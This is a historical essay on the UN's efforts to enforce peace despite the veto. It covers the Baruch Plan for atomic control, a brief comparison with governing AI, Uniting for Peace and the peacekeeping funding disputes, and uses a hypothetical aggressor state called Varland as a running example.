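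Most of the case against the design comes from the Council's own members. Belgium's delegate, Fernand van Langenhove, complained on 4 June that the system would not apply to wars by great powers, the only ones likely to break world peace. Sir Alexander Cadogan, for Britain, conceded a few days later that any permanent member could halt the UN's forces with its vote and that there was "no way" around it. China's delegate said the Charter did not envisage aggression by a permanent member.

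Cadogan had a partial answer in Article 51 of the Charter, which allows states to defend themselves and one another after an armed attack until the Council has taken the necessary measures. If a permanent member attacked someone and then vetoed any response, the others could still use the contingents they had prepared for the Council. This might well have worked militarily, but the states would have been acting as an alliance, not under the Council's orders. They would also have had to replace the aggressor's contingent and draw up new plans, since its officers sat on the committee that wrote the original ones.

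Brazil's delegate, João Carlos Muniz, thought that abolishing the veto would not solve the problem either, because a major power could still refuse to help build a force that might act against its will and interests. The UN had only what he called a "borrowed power", and depended on national industries to arm and supply its troops. He still hoped that a limited force could improve as governments learned to accept limits on their sovereignty.

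The Cold War largely explains why the Council got no troops even for use against small states, although the five permanent members had some common interest there and had already agreed on 25 articles. It may not be the full explanation, since they concluded no Article 43 agreements after the Cold War either. The system's design explains why the forces would have been no use against a permanent member, however well the talks had gone. If Gromyko had accepted every Western text in July 1947 and each parliament had ratified its agreement, the Council could have sent a large, mobile army against Varland's nerve agent factory, provided that no permanent member chose to protect Varland.

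## The Baruch Plan for an atomic authority without a veto, 1945–1949

In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada proposed a UN commission to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses. The Soviet Union agreed in December, and on 24 January 1946 the General Assembly's first resolution created the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Its members were the eleven states on the Security Council plus Canada, and it could only recommend a plan. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for the US Congress, the Soviet Union insisted on close ties between the Commission and the Security Council, and in exchange accepted an American demand that the work proceed by stages.

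The United States then proposed an authority that would run mines and factories inside its members' territory, backed by punishments that no permanent member could veto. Neither the League nor the UN had held comparable powers.

### Why the American consultants rejected inspection alone

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare an American position. The committee recruited five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government agency that built dams and generated power. The leading scientist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The other three were executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies. The consultants finished what became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report in about seven weeks.

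In the report, formally titled *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the obvious plan of banning atomic bombs, letting every country run its own atomic industry and sending inspectors to check. Making reactor fuel and making bombs involve mostly the same steps, so inspectors would have to work out what a government meant to do with material it was allowed to have. The report cites an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single plant that separated uranium by gaseous diffusion. Besides checking meters and accounts, they would have to keep track of where scientists worked, and probably students too.

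The consultants doubted that good scientists would take jobs as inspectors, which offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Less able inspectors might not recognise a new process. Hundreds of foreigners asking questions in factories would cause friction everywhere, and the consultants expected Americans to dislike it as much as anyone.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 treated rivalry between governments as its main concern. A government that suspected another of cheating would have a strong reason to start a secret programme, even if the other was innocent. More inspectors would not remove the suspicion while each country kept plants that it could convert to make bombs.

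### Ownership and a year's warning

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium, the only known raw materials for a bomb. It would operate the mines, the refineries, the reactors that made plutonium and the plants that separated uranium. It would also do research on atomic explosives, so that no government could get ahead of it. (Euratom, a later European body, became the legal owner of much of its members' nuclear material, though not of their plants.)

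Governments and companies would keep the activities that the consultants considered safe, such as small research reactors, under licence from the authority. Many of these would use "denatured" fuel, which contained an added isotope meant to spoil it for bombs but not for power. Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), which draws lessons from the episode for governing AI and similar technologies, describes denaturing as a speculative fix that did not work out. The consultants had warned that new discoveries might undo it.

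International ownership of uranium mines would have made violations easier to prove. Under a ban with inspections, a country could mine uranium for power stations, and inspectors would have to show that it was diverting some of the uranium to other uses. Under the consultants' plan, a country that opened its own mine would already be in violation, whatever it intended. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says that "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". Inspectors would still have to look for hidden mines and plants, but the consultants thought that a secret programme running from mine to bomb would be too big to conceal.

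A host government might also seize the authority's plants, and any UN guard would be little more than a token against a national army. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* therefore proposes spreading plants and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance", so that if a government seized those on its soil, its rivals would have similar ones on theirs. The authority would also keep stocks of bomb material small. The consultants estimated that a government that seized them would then need a year or more to make enough bombs to influence a war, and other countries could use that time to prepare.

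The plan contained no penalties and did not specify who would order a response to a violation. According to Wu, the consultants expected a violation to lead to war but considered the arrangements for it a political matter. One of them imagined a ruler sending soldiers to expel the authority's staff. In this scenario, the other members would go to war with conventional weapons, and their aircraft would bomb the atomic plant first.

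In the inequality *p* × *C* > *G*, ownership raises *p*, the chance of discovery, because a breach is easier to recognise. Spreading out the plants lowers *G*, the gain from cheating, because seizing them brings no lasting lead. The consultants let *C*, the harm the violator expects, depend on what other governments chose to do.

The strategic balance required plants in the Soviet Union, which had none in 1946. If the scheme had broken down, a rival would have been closer to a bomb, and several powers would have begun an arms race with factories already built. A small country without plants would have depended on others to protect it.

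### What Baruch changed

In March 1946 President Truman appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier in his seventies whom the Senate trusted, to represent the United States on the Commission. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants. He kept the atomic authority they had proposed but thought warning of a violation gave too little protection. On 14 June he opened the Commission's first session with a speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), in which he told delegates they had to choose between world peace and world destruction.

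He added penalties. The American proposals named five serious offences:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb
- possessing or separating material suitable for one
- seizing a plant that the authority owned or licensed
- wilfully interfering with the authority's work
- running a dangerous project without a licence or in breach of one

Baruch wanted the treaty to fix the punishments in advance, but left the negotiators to decide how severe they should be. He accepted that the last resort might be war.

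Baruch also wanted to remove the veto over punishment. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a cable the Australian foreign minister sent home, records Baruch's words: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He stressed that this applied only to atomic energy and that the veto would stay for everything else.

The proposal to remove the veto reversed American policy. While helping to write the UN Charter, American officials had looked for ways to overrule a single permanent member, but they gave up because their government would not let anyone order American forces into action without its consent. In 1946 the United States risked less by giving up the veto on atomic energy alone, since it could usually count on most of the votes in the UN, unlike the Soviet Union.

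The consultants' only requirement on timing was that control of raw materials come first. They left the rest of the schedule to negotiation, and Acheson's committee pointed out that the plan set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. Baruch proposed that the United States stop production and dispose of its bombs only after the controls and punishments were working. Until then, it would hand over information and plants only as each stage required.

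Baruch also yielded to the mining companies. He gave the authority "dominion" over uranium and thorium instead of a clear right to run every mine, so governments and private companies could still mine under its supervision.

When Baruch consulted Acheson, Lilienthal and their colleagues, they unanimously opposed the penalties because they thought such measures were politically unworkable at the time. Among the military chiefs, Dwight Eisenhower and Chester Nimitz also had doubts, while Carl Spaatz of the air force was in favour. Truman sided with Baruch.

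### The Gromyko plan

Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet proposals on 19 June, five days after Baruch's speech.

| Question | Baruch plan | Gromyko plan |
|---|---|---|
| What comes first? | A treaty creating the authority, which starts with raw materials | A treaty banning the making, keeping and use of atomic weapons |
| When does the United States give up its bombs? | After the controls are working, with no date | Within three months of the ban taking effect |
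| Who runs the dangerous plants? | The authority | National governments |
| Who may inspect? | The authority's staff, with free access | Nobody at first; a committee would study how to secure compliance |
| How do countries share scientific knowledge? | In stages, as the authority needs it | Through exchanges that another committee would arrange |
| Who punishes a breach? | The Security Council, without a veto | Each state under its own laws; the veto stays for action by the Council |

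Gromyko argued that nobody needed a stockpile of bombs if everyone agreed that atomic energy should serve only peaceful ends. Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*, a press report from July 1946, says he insisted that nations would punish violators within their own borders. National courts could deal with a rogue scientist or company, but a government that deliberately built a bomb would be very unlikely to prosecute itself. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, responded by listing earlier weapons bans that had failed.

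Each government proposed a plan that placed more of the transition's risk on the other. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to give up its bombs before any system existed to detect Soviet ones. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to accept foreign control on its territory while the United States still had a monopoly on atomic weapons.

### The vote of December 1946

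In July Gromyko rejected the American proposals, as a whole and in their separate parts. The Commission turned to its scientists, who reported in the autumn that they saw no technical reason why effective control should be impossible. The Soviet scientist accepted this finding only as hypothetical, because it rested on information the Americans had chosen to release.

Baruch forced a decision on 5 December by submitting a text for the Commission's report. Gromyko cabled the text to the foreign ministry in Moscow on 16 December (*Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, 1946) and stopped taking part in the debate the next day, saying he needed more time.

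The Commission adopted its first report on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In a dispatch for the New York Herald Tribune, Kihss (1946) called it a triumph for the American plan. But the report was only a recommendation to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Baruch resigned within days.

### The veto over inspections and the veto over punishment

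The first report proposed that no government be able to block the agency's daily work or the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union made some concessions on the agency's work but none on punishment.

The first report ruled out any use of a veto to "obstruct the course of control or inspection", so a permanent member could not stop the agency from inspecting a laboratory in an allied country. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had accepted the principle during the autumn's Assembly debates. On 30 December Gromyko repeated that the inspecting bodies should decide by majority "in appropriate cases", but he did not explain which cases were appropriate.

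If inspectors found a bomb factory, the agency would report it to the parties to the treaty, the General Assembly and the Security Council. Under the first report, no state could then use a veto to protect a wilful violator from punishment. Gromyko, quoted by Kihss, objected that this undermined the unanimity of the five great powers and contradicted the Charter.

Wu, following the historian Bernhard Bechhoefer, thinks Baruch may have missed an opportunity by not exploring the Soviet concession. One possible compromise was majority rule inside the agency, with the veto kept for sanctions. No permanent member could then have stopped inspectors from gathering and publishing evidence, though it could still have blocked the Council's response. But the Soviet Union had not accepted the agency's ownership of plants or its right of free access, so this compromise would have settled only part of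 the dispute.

### Whether a voting rule could punish a great power

Several prominent Americans, including Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and the secretary of commerce, Henry Wallace, thought the fight over the veto was pointless. They reasoned that if the Soviet Union broke the treaty and built bombs, the only serious punishment would be war or the threat of it. Other countries could still fight despite a Security Council veto, and a majority vote would not make the war easier to fight. Wallace wrote that once a country violated the treaty, the others would be free to do whatever they thought necessary.

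Baruch replied that a seizure would give three months to a year of warning, which he expected technology to shorten, and that this left no time for a long debate about how to respond. "The bomb does not wait upon debate," he told the Commission. He also argued that a country considering a breach should know beforehand that it would be punished. In December he added that only a country planning to break the treaty would want a veto. Gromyko called such remarks "light-minded".

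The American delegation also offered a legal answer that partly conceded the critics' point. It suggested that the treaty might widen the meaning of "armed attack" in Article 51 of the Charter to include some of the steps towards an atomic attack. States could then respond without a Council vote, so abolishing the veto would matter much less.

The critics were right about the Soviet Union itself. Baruch's rule could have made a war against it lawful and obliged more countries to support that war, but it could not have made the war less terrible or governments more willing to start one. The rule would have been more useful against a smaller country like Varland, because its protector could no longer have blocked sanctions. The dispute also helped Gromyko in public, because he could defend a voting rule that the United States had supported a year earlier and spend less time explaining why his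 government would not admit inspectors.

### From deadlock to suspension

In March 1947 the Security Council sent the problem back to the Commission. The Soviet Union proposed twelve amendments to the first report, including one that called for the "destruction" of atomic weapons. The American delegate answered that the danger lay in the nuclear fuel, which would remain after a bomb was dismantled. The Soviet delegate would not discuss control of the fuel separately from destruction, and the members could not agree on what "destruction" meant.

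The Soviet Union did move towards inspection in 1947. It offered periodic visits to declared plants but rejected inspectors stationed permanently in a country, and its proposals barely covered undeclared plants. The majority wanted much more, and the Commission's second report, of September 1947, set out 21 proposals on inspections and surveys, some of which required a warrant from a national or international court before a search. Ten members approved the report, the Soviet Union voted against it and Poland abstained, but the Council never took it up.

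In May 1948 the Commission reported an impasse. The Soviet Union vetoed a Council resolution to approve all three of its reports. That autumn the General Assembly endorsed the majority plan in a non-binding resolution, by 40 votes to 6 with 4 abstentions. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and in November the Assembly suspended the Commission's work. The IAEA, founded in 1957, was much weaker than the proposed authority and did not own mines or run national plants.

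### Explanations of the failure

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They doubt that better-informed policymaking would have changed the result. Some causes were stronger than others.

Joseph Stalin's determination to have a bomb was probably enough on its own to defeat the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing partly on David Holloway, a historian who has worked with Soviet archives, hold that Stalin was fully committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945. Stalin does not seem to have feared an arms race, and he opposed foreign inspection missions on Soviet soil. The first Soviet reactor began operating on 25 December 1946, five days before the Commission voted. Holloway also quotes Gromyko as saying that "Stalin would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". But Gromyko said this some forty years later, and he added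 that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his weapons either, so the remark does not settle what Stalin would have done if the Americans had offered to disarm first.

Truman had no intention of making that offer. In July 1946 he wrote to Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. The United States had sent most of its wartime army home while the Soviet Union kept large forces, and American officials saw the bomb as the counterweight. Many also expected the American lead to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb. The scientific advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had said three or four, which was about right. Officials who accepted Groves's estimate had little reason to make concessions in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the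 middle of that year the administration had lost any hope of agreement, and that both it and the Soviet Union were negotiating for propaganda.

The order of the steps made both governments more suspicious. The authority would begin by surveying raw materials, which would reveal to the Americans how much uranium the Soviet Union had. Wallace complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, the state of its research and its uranium supplies, and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on with the game. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because the United States could have stopped after the early stages having given up very little. They count the survey among Baruch's changes, but *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had already made control of raw materials the first task, and it assured Americans that they would be in a favourable position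 if the plan broke down.

The two sides also disagreed about what the controls should be, not only about the order of steps. In the autumn of 1948 the Soviet delegate, Andrei Vyshinsky, offered to let the ban and the controls take effect at the same time, but this disagreement still prevented a deal. The Soviet Union also had less to lose by making this offer by then, because it was less than a year from having a bomb.

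Inspection was a harder problem because inspections thorough enough to reveal cheating could also expose a country to attack. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a transparency-security trade-off. Soviet leaders had much to hide, including how badly the war had damaged the economy, and a survey of mines and factories would also have helped American bomber crews find targets. But less intrusive inspections could not have assured the Americans that there was no secret programme, and the Soviet test of 1949 did surprise most of their intelligence officers. Gromyko called the proposed inspections incompatible with sovereignty, and he called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable".

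Baruch's demand to abolish the veto over punishment received the most attention, but it was probably the least important obstacle. If he had dropped it, the Soviet Union would still have objected to foreign managers and inspectors, and Stalin would still have wanted a bomb. The demand did add to an existing Soviet fear of American control. Vyshinsky complained in 1948 that the United States would dominate the agency because it could always count on a majority, and the votes of 1946 and 1947 gave him some grounds for saying so.

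Zaidi and Dafoe think only very different circumstances could have produced an agreement. Their examples include a Soviet Union content with junior status, a rough balance of conventional and nuclear forces, and leaders who worried far more about a long arms race. They acknowledge that this is a single case and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

### How nuclear technology differs from AI

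Zaidi and Dafoe chose the Baruch Plan as a comparison for AI because governments took both the promise and the danger of atomic energy seriously from the start. They also listed weaknesses in the comparison.

| Point of comparison | Nuclear technology in the 1940s | AI, as Zaidi and Dafoe described it in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Governments | Mainly private companies |
| Secrecy | Heavily guarded, though the basic science was known | More public and international |
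| Economic use | Uncertain, at a few sites | Already large and worldwide, with lower barriers to entry |
| Recognising the danger | Fairly easy | Harder, because accident risks are subtle and depend on theory |
| Preventing accidents | Easier | Harder, because the systems are complex and adaptive |
| Verification | Others can observe tests and control the supply chain with little disruption to industry | Harder |
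| Military value | Levels off once a country can strike back after an attack | No obvious limit |
| Historical setting | The end of a catastrophic war, with two destroyed cities as a warning | Perhaps no visible disaster before governments have to act |
| Great powers | Recent allies with incompatible economic systems and little knowledge of each other | Less directly opposed and better informed about each other |

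Some of these differences would make a similar authority harder to create. The consultants of 1946 could propose outlawing whole activities because few people outside the bomb programmes needed a plutonium reactor or a uranium separation plant. A comparable ban on national or private AI development would affect businesses in most countries. The difference in the last row is the most encouraging, but it depends on relations between governments, which can change faster than the technology. The United States and the Soviet Union were allies until 1945, less than a year before Baruch spoke.

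## The General Assembly's attempt to act in the Council's place, 1950–1965

In June 1950 the Security Council was able to back the use of force against North Korea only because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. When the Soviet delegate returned, the United States took its case to the General Assembly, where no member has a veto. The Assembly could recommend and even organise an operation, but it could not oblige governments to send troops, and by 1965 it had given up trying to make them pay for its operations.

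### Korea and the empty Soviet seat

The Soviet delegate walked out of the Security Council in January 1950 because it would not give China's seat to the new communist government in Beijing. He was still absent when North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June. Within two weeks the Council had called on the North to withdraw, recommended that UN members help the South, and asked them to put their troops under an American commander. The Soviet Union called these resolutions illegal because it had not agreed to them, but the other Council members treated its absence as an abstention.

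The Council could only recommend military help for South Korea, since it had no Article 43 agreements. President Truman had ordered American aircraft and ships into action hours before the Council made its recommendation. Sixteen members sent combat units, but Americans and South Koreans made up most of the force.

The Soviet delegate came back on 1 August, when it was his country's turn to preside, and in September he vetoed a resolution condemning North Korea. The war went on under the resolutions the Council had already passed, but the Council could not add to them.

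### How Uniting for Peace works

Dean Acheson, by then the American secretary of state, wanted a procedure that would still work after the next veto. The US State Department's *Text of Draft United States Resolution Entitled “Uniting For Peace”* (1950) went to other delegations on 25 September. The UN General Assembly passed *Uniting for peace* (1950), or resolution 377, on 3 November by 52 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions. Only the Soviet Union and its allies voted against it.

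Suppose that Varland attacks a neighbour with its nerve agent, and a permanent member vetoes sanctions.

1. The trigger. The Council must have failed to act because its permanent members disagree, in a case where there appears to be a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.
2. The session. If the Assembly is not already meeting, any seven Council members (nine since the Council was enlarged), or a majority of all UN members, can call an emergency special session within 24 hours. The Council's vote to call one is procedural, so Varland's protector cannot veto it.
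3. The recommendation. By a two-thirds majority of those voting, the Assembly can recommend collective measures against Varland, including armed force.
4. The response. Each government decides for itself whether to follow the recommendation.

The procedure avoids the veto, but the resulting resolutions do not bind states as the Council's can. Governments that want to act against Varland gain political support and perhaps a better legal case, but others may keep trading with it.

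The resolution also recommended that every member keep units within its own forces that it could promptly lend to the UN (United Nations, 1950). Members were to report these units to a new Collective Measures Committee of fourteen states. Only a handful of smaller countries, including Norway and Denmark, offered specific units. Others cited their own defence or the troops they already had in Korea. Even a government that named a battalion could still refuse to send it, because it would do so only "in accordance with its constitutional processes".

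According to Gulf Today (2023), the Committee lasted only two years, and neither it nor a companion body for observing trouble spots ever played a major role. In a second part of the resolution (reproduced by the Jewish Virtual Library), the Assembly asked the Council to put Article 43 into effect as soon as possible, but the Council did not do so.

The Assembly used its new role against China, whose troops had entered the Korean War in late 1950. In February 1951 it found that China had committed aggression, and in May it recommended an embargo on arms, oil and other strategic goods. The United States and its allies applied the embargo, but the Soviet Union kept supplying China.

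### Suez and Hungary, 1956

Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October 1956, and Britain and France soon joined in to regain control of the Suez Canal, which Egypt had nationalised. Britain and France vetoed resolutions in the Council. Seven other Council members then called the first emergency special session, and the Assembly demanded a ceasefire and a withdrawal. It also asked the Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld, to plan a force to supervise the ceasefire and withdrawal.

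The United Nations Emergency Force had about 6,000 soldiers from ten countries, none of them a permanent member of the Council. It had no enforcement power. Hammarskjöld reported that the Assembly could create a force with the consent of the countries supplying it, but could not station it in a country whose government objected. Egypt admitted the force in 1956 and told it to leave in May 1967. The force left, and Egypt and Israel were at war within three weeks of the demand.

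Britain and France withdrew mainly because the United States refused to help support the pound until they did. The Assembly's vote made that pressure easier to justify, and the UN force let both governments leave with more dignity.

In the same week, Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary. The Soviet Union vetoed a Council resolution, then refused to withdraw when a second emergency session of the Assembly called on it to do so. It did not need American money, and no government was willing to fight it over Hungary.

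### The bills and the members that refused to pay

Hammarskjöld first proposed that countries supplying units should cover the units' pay and equipment, with the rest financed outside the normal UN budget. In December 1956 the Assembly divided the first $10 million among all members in proportion to their regular dues. For 1960 it charged them $20 million.

The operation in the Congo was far more expensive. The country became independent of Belgium on 30 June 1960. Within days its army mutinied, Belgian troops intervened and the province of Katanga declared independence. On 14 July the Council authorised military help for the Congolese government, and the Soviet Union voted in favour. The force grew to nearly 20,000 soldiers and stayed for four years. The Assembly charged members $48.5 million for less than six months of 1960 and $100 million for the first ten months of 1961, when the UN's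 entire regular budget was about $70 million a year.

Many members did not pay. *Dissenting Opinion of President Winiarski* (1962) reports that at the end of 1961, 35 members had paid their share for the Congo for 1960 and 64 had not. For 1961, only 21 had paid and 78 had not. Some of the governments that had not paid were short of money or merely late.

Hansard (1964), the record of the British Parliament, lists the smaller group of persistent debtors: seventeen countries that might be two years behind in April 1964, owing about $94 million in total. The Soviet Union owed $54.8 million of this, and its allies, including two Soviet republics with their own UN seats, owed another $20 million. China owed $14.8 million because its government controlled only Taiwan but was still assessed as a great power. Hansard (1965) shows that by January 1965 the list had shrunk to sixteen countries but included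 France, Belgium and South Africa.

The Soviet Union argued that only the Security Council could take action to keep the peace, so the Assembly had no right to create the Suez force or to charge for it. The Soviet delegation had abstained in 1956 instead of voting against the force, explaining that Egypt, as the victim, had been compelled to accept it. This argument was harder to apply to the Congo because the Council had approved that operation. There, the Soviet Union objected that the Secretary-General had chosen which countries sent troops, a choice that the Charter leaves to the Council. It had also come to believe that Hammarskjöld was helping the enemies of the Congolese prime minister, Patrice Lumumba.

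France had doubts about the Suez force too, but the US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to Secretary of State Rusk* notes that it paid its share. It refused to pay for the Congo operation. The French government held that a recommendation binds only the states that accept it, and that the Assembly could not make one binding by billing members for it. Belgium had its own dispute with the UN over harm to Belgian citizens and property in the Congo.

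Albania argued in the UN General Assembly's *1331st Plenary Meeting* (1965) that the powers responsible for the operations, or those that had used them for imperialist ends, should pay for them. The claim was more political than legal, but other members found it easy to understand in the case of Suez, where Britain, France and Israel had caused the crisis.

### The Certain Expenses opinion

In December 1961 the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether its spending on the two forces counted as "expenses of the Organization", which members must share under Article 17 of the Charter. The Assembly rejected a French amendment that would have first asked whether the decisions to spend the money conformed with the Charter. JTA's *Soviet Argues at World Court Against U.N. Forces in Gaza Area* reported on the hearings in May 1962, where Grigory Tunkin argued the Soviet case and Abram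 Chayes the American one.

The International Court of Justice's *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962) held, by nine votes to five, that the disputed peacekeeping costs were UN expenses under Article 17 of the Charter. The majority reasoned that the article covers "the expenses" without limiting them to administrative ones. The drafters knew how to make that distinction, because they used the word "administrative" in the same article for the budgets of other UN agencies. The majority also noted that the Assembly had set aside money every year since 1947 for unforeseen costs of keeping the peace.

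The judges then considered Article 11, which requires the Assembly to refer to the Council any question on which "action" is necessary. A broad reading of "action" would have kept the Assembly out of peacekeeping altogether. The majority took the word to mean coercive or enforcement action, which only the Council can order. They also reasoned that the Council's "primary" responsibility for peace was not exclusive. The Assembly could therefore recommend and organise operations that the countries concerned had agreed to.

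Both forces passed this test. The force in Egypt was there by consent, while the one in the Congo had no authority to fight any state, and the Council had repeatedly confirmed the Secretary-General's actions there. The Court might have had more trouble with the Congo a few months later, when UN troops ended Katanga's secession by force, though Katanga was a province and not a state.

The majority also rejected the argument that Article 43 agreements were the only proper way to pay for peace operations. Even if such agreements had existed, a country could have insisted that the UN cover part of its costs. And the judges did not accept that the Charter left the Council "impotent" in an emergency without such agreements.

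The International Court of Justice's most far-reaching point was that the UN could owe money for an operation even if the wrong body had launched it. The Court presumed that the UN acts within its powers when it acts for one of its stated purposes. A mistake about which body should act might be irregular as an internal matter but still bind the UN, much as a company can be bound by an employee who exceeds his authority. Airlines and suppliers that had dealt with the Secretary-General in good faith would not have to check whether the Charter allowed that body to launch the operation before billing the UN.

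Bohdan Winiarski, the Polish president of the Court, thought the majority had wrongly treated a method as lawful because its purpose was worthy. He wrote that the Charter's drafters had preferred to give up some useful action rather than upset the balance between the UN's bodies, and he cited the veto as proof. He could not see when a recommendation that a state was free to ignore became binding on "the most vital point", its money. He added that contributors had paid for the Korean operation voluntarily, so practice did not support a duty to pay. He also argued that a loyal member might have no way to protest except by withholding its share.

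In *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Koretsky* (1962), the Soviet judge Vladimir Koretsky attacked the distinction between peacekeeping and enforcement. He argued that soldiers sent to "secure" a ceasefire must be ready to use force if someone breaks it, whatever the parties consented to at the start. He also argued that the Charter does not provide for a UN army, only for national forces at the Council's disposal. The first argument has some weight, since peacekeepers have often ended up fighting. But it does not show that the Suez force was an enforcement operation, because the force could stay only as long as Egypt wanted it.

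Four of the five dissenting judges came from the Soviet Union, Poland, France and Argentina, each of which was on at least one of the lists of debtors. The pattern is only suggestive, because judges of the Court do not represent their governments, but it did not help the opinion's authority with the governments that had lost.

The opinion was advisory, and the judges had decided only what counted as an expense. Fitzmaurice agreed with the result but complained in *Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice* that the Court had not declared what members were obliged to pay, which was the guidance the Assembly needed. According to a United Nations summary record, one delegation told the Assembly's budget committee that four of the nine judges in the majority had written reservations, and that this mattered as much as the vote. In December 1962 the Assembly accepted the opinion by 76 votes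 to 17, with 8 abstentions, but the Soviet Union and France still did not pay.

### The threat to take away votes

The Charter's only penalty for debt is in Article 19, under which a member two years behind on its contributions "shall have no vote" in the Assembly unless the Assembly accepts that the member could not help falling behind. The United States maintained that the loss of the vote was automatic. The Soviet Union replied that it could not be in arrears on illegal bills. JTA's *New Soviet Regime Refuses to Finance U.N. Forces in Gaza Area* reported that in the autumn of 1964 the Soviet UN delegate told the Secretary-General, now U Thant, that the new leadership in Moscow would not contribute "a single kopeck".

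Time's *United Nations Red Green or Yellow* reported that the United States had threatened to cut its contributions drastically, which then made up 37 per cent of the UN's operating budget, if the Assembly did not apply Article 19. The Soviet Union threatened to review its attitude to the UN, which most members took to mean that it might leave.

The Assembly opened on 1 December 1964 under a truce. Time's *United Nations in Limbo* quotes the terms, which limited the Assembly to business it could settle "without objection". Without votes, members did not have to decide whether the Soviet Union could vote. They admitted three new countries without a ballot, and the Assembly's president, Alex Quaison-Sackey of Ghana, settled contested elections by sounding out delegations in private. The British delegate later called the session a "vast voteless wilderness".

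It came close to breaking down on 18 February 1965. Albania, which was more than two years behind in its payments, insisted on a vote about returning to normal business. The United States let the vote go ahead on the grounds that it was procedural and did not affect the American position. Albania lost, but it boasted afterwards that the members had called the American bluff by voting at all.

By then American officials were looking for a way out. In the first half of 1965, *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)* advised President Lyndon Johnson against forcing a confrontation that the United States probably could not get and might well lose. Bundy saw a "silver lining" in that the United States, too, might one day not want to pay for a UN operation. Secretary of State Dean Rusk reported that Canada could no longer support the American position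 and that Britain wanted to go further towards excusing the debtors. He wrote in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Johnson* that a right not to pay would also protect the United States against the growing African and Asian majority in the Assembly.

On 16 August Arthur Goldberg, the new American ambassador, announced that the United States would stop pressing for Article 19 to be applied and would claim the same freedom not to pay that others had taken. On 1 September the Assembly agreed, without a vote, that no member would raise the article over the Suez and Congo forces. It asked members to make up the shortfall through voluntary contributions, and asked the richer countries to give substantial sums.

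### Why the legal victory produced so little money

The UN knew exactly what each member owed, and the Court had backed the assessments in an advisory opinion, but there was no penalty that the debtors feared and the other members would impose. The Soviet Union valued its Assembly vote, but it also valued the principle that a majority could not charge it for operations it opposed. Moscow judged correctly that most governments would rather lose the money than risk the Soviet Union leaving the UN.

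The sums were also small compared with the damage that collecting them might do. Bundy thought the American public would accept that it made no sense to "ruin" the UN over a few million dollars. The United States also had an interest in backing down. It had won most Assembly votes in the 1950s but could expect to lose more as former colonies joined, so a rule that forced every member to pay was becoming less attractive to it.

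Voluntary contributions did not fill the gap. According to a US State Department document from after the settlement, the United States did not intend to give anything at that point because "we caved on Article 19" and others should do their part. An April 1966 newspaper article in Papers Past put the Soviet debt at $62 million and the French debt at $17.6 million, and reported that Moscow had still not paid the contribution it had pledged.

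The Council authorised nearly all later peacekeeping forces, which put them back under the veto. Since 1973 the permanent members have also paid a larger share of peacekeeping costs than of the regular budget. Because a permanent member can block an operation it does not want to finance, this arrangement avoids another quarrel over payment like that of 1964, but it leaves the Assembly with little part in starting operations.

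### Later emergency sessions

Members have continued to use Uniting for Peace when a veto blocks the Council, mostly to condemn.

| Crisis | Veto in the Council | What the Assembly called for | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suez, 1956 | Britain and France | Ceasefire and withdrawal | Withdrawal, under American financial pressure |
| Hungary, 1956 | Soviet Union | Soviet withdrawal | Soviet troops stayed |
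| Afghanistan, 1980 | Soviet Union | Withdrawal of foreign troops | Soviet troops stayed until 1989 |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Russia | Russian withdrawal | Russia declared four more regions annexed |
| Gaza, 2023 | United States | Humanitarian ceasefire | Fighting continued through 2024 |

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Security Council called an emergency session of the General Assembly despite Russia's vote against it. On 2 March the Assembly demanded that Russia withdraw, by 141 votes to 5 with 35 abstentions. Many of the countries that voted in favour imposed no sanctions, and those that did acted through the European Union or on their own. In April the Assembly used the one penalty it could impose itself and suspended Russia from the UN Human Rights Council, whose members it elects. That month it also decided to hold a public debate within ten working days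 of any veto. Support had fallen by February 2025, when an Assembly resolution backing Ukraine passed with 93 votes and the United States voted against it alongside Russia.

### The UN's shortage of money in 2025 and 2026

The United States is now the largest debtor. Members owed about $1.6 billion to the regular budget at the end of 2025, and early in 2026 Secretary-General Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse". The UN abolished some 2,900 posts on 1 January. Its regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, about 7 per cent less than in 2025, and in July the Assembly cut the peacekeeping budget by a tenth, to $5.1 billion. *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, points out that a smaller budget does not make members pay their contributions.

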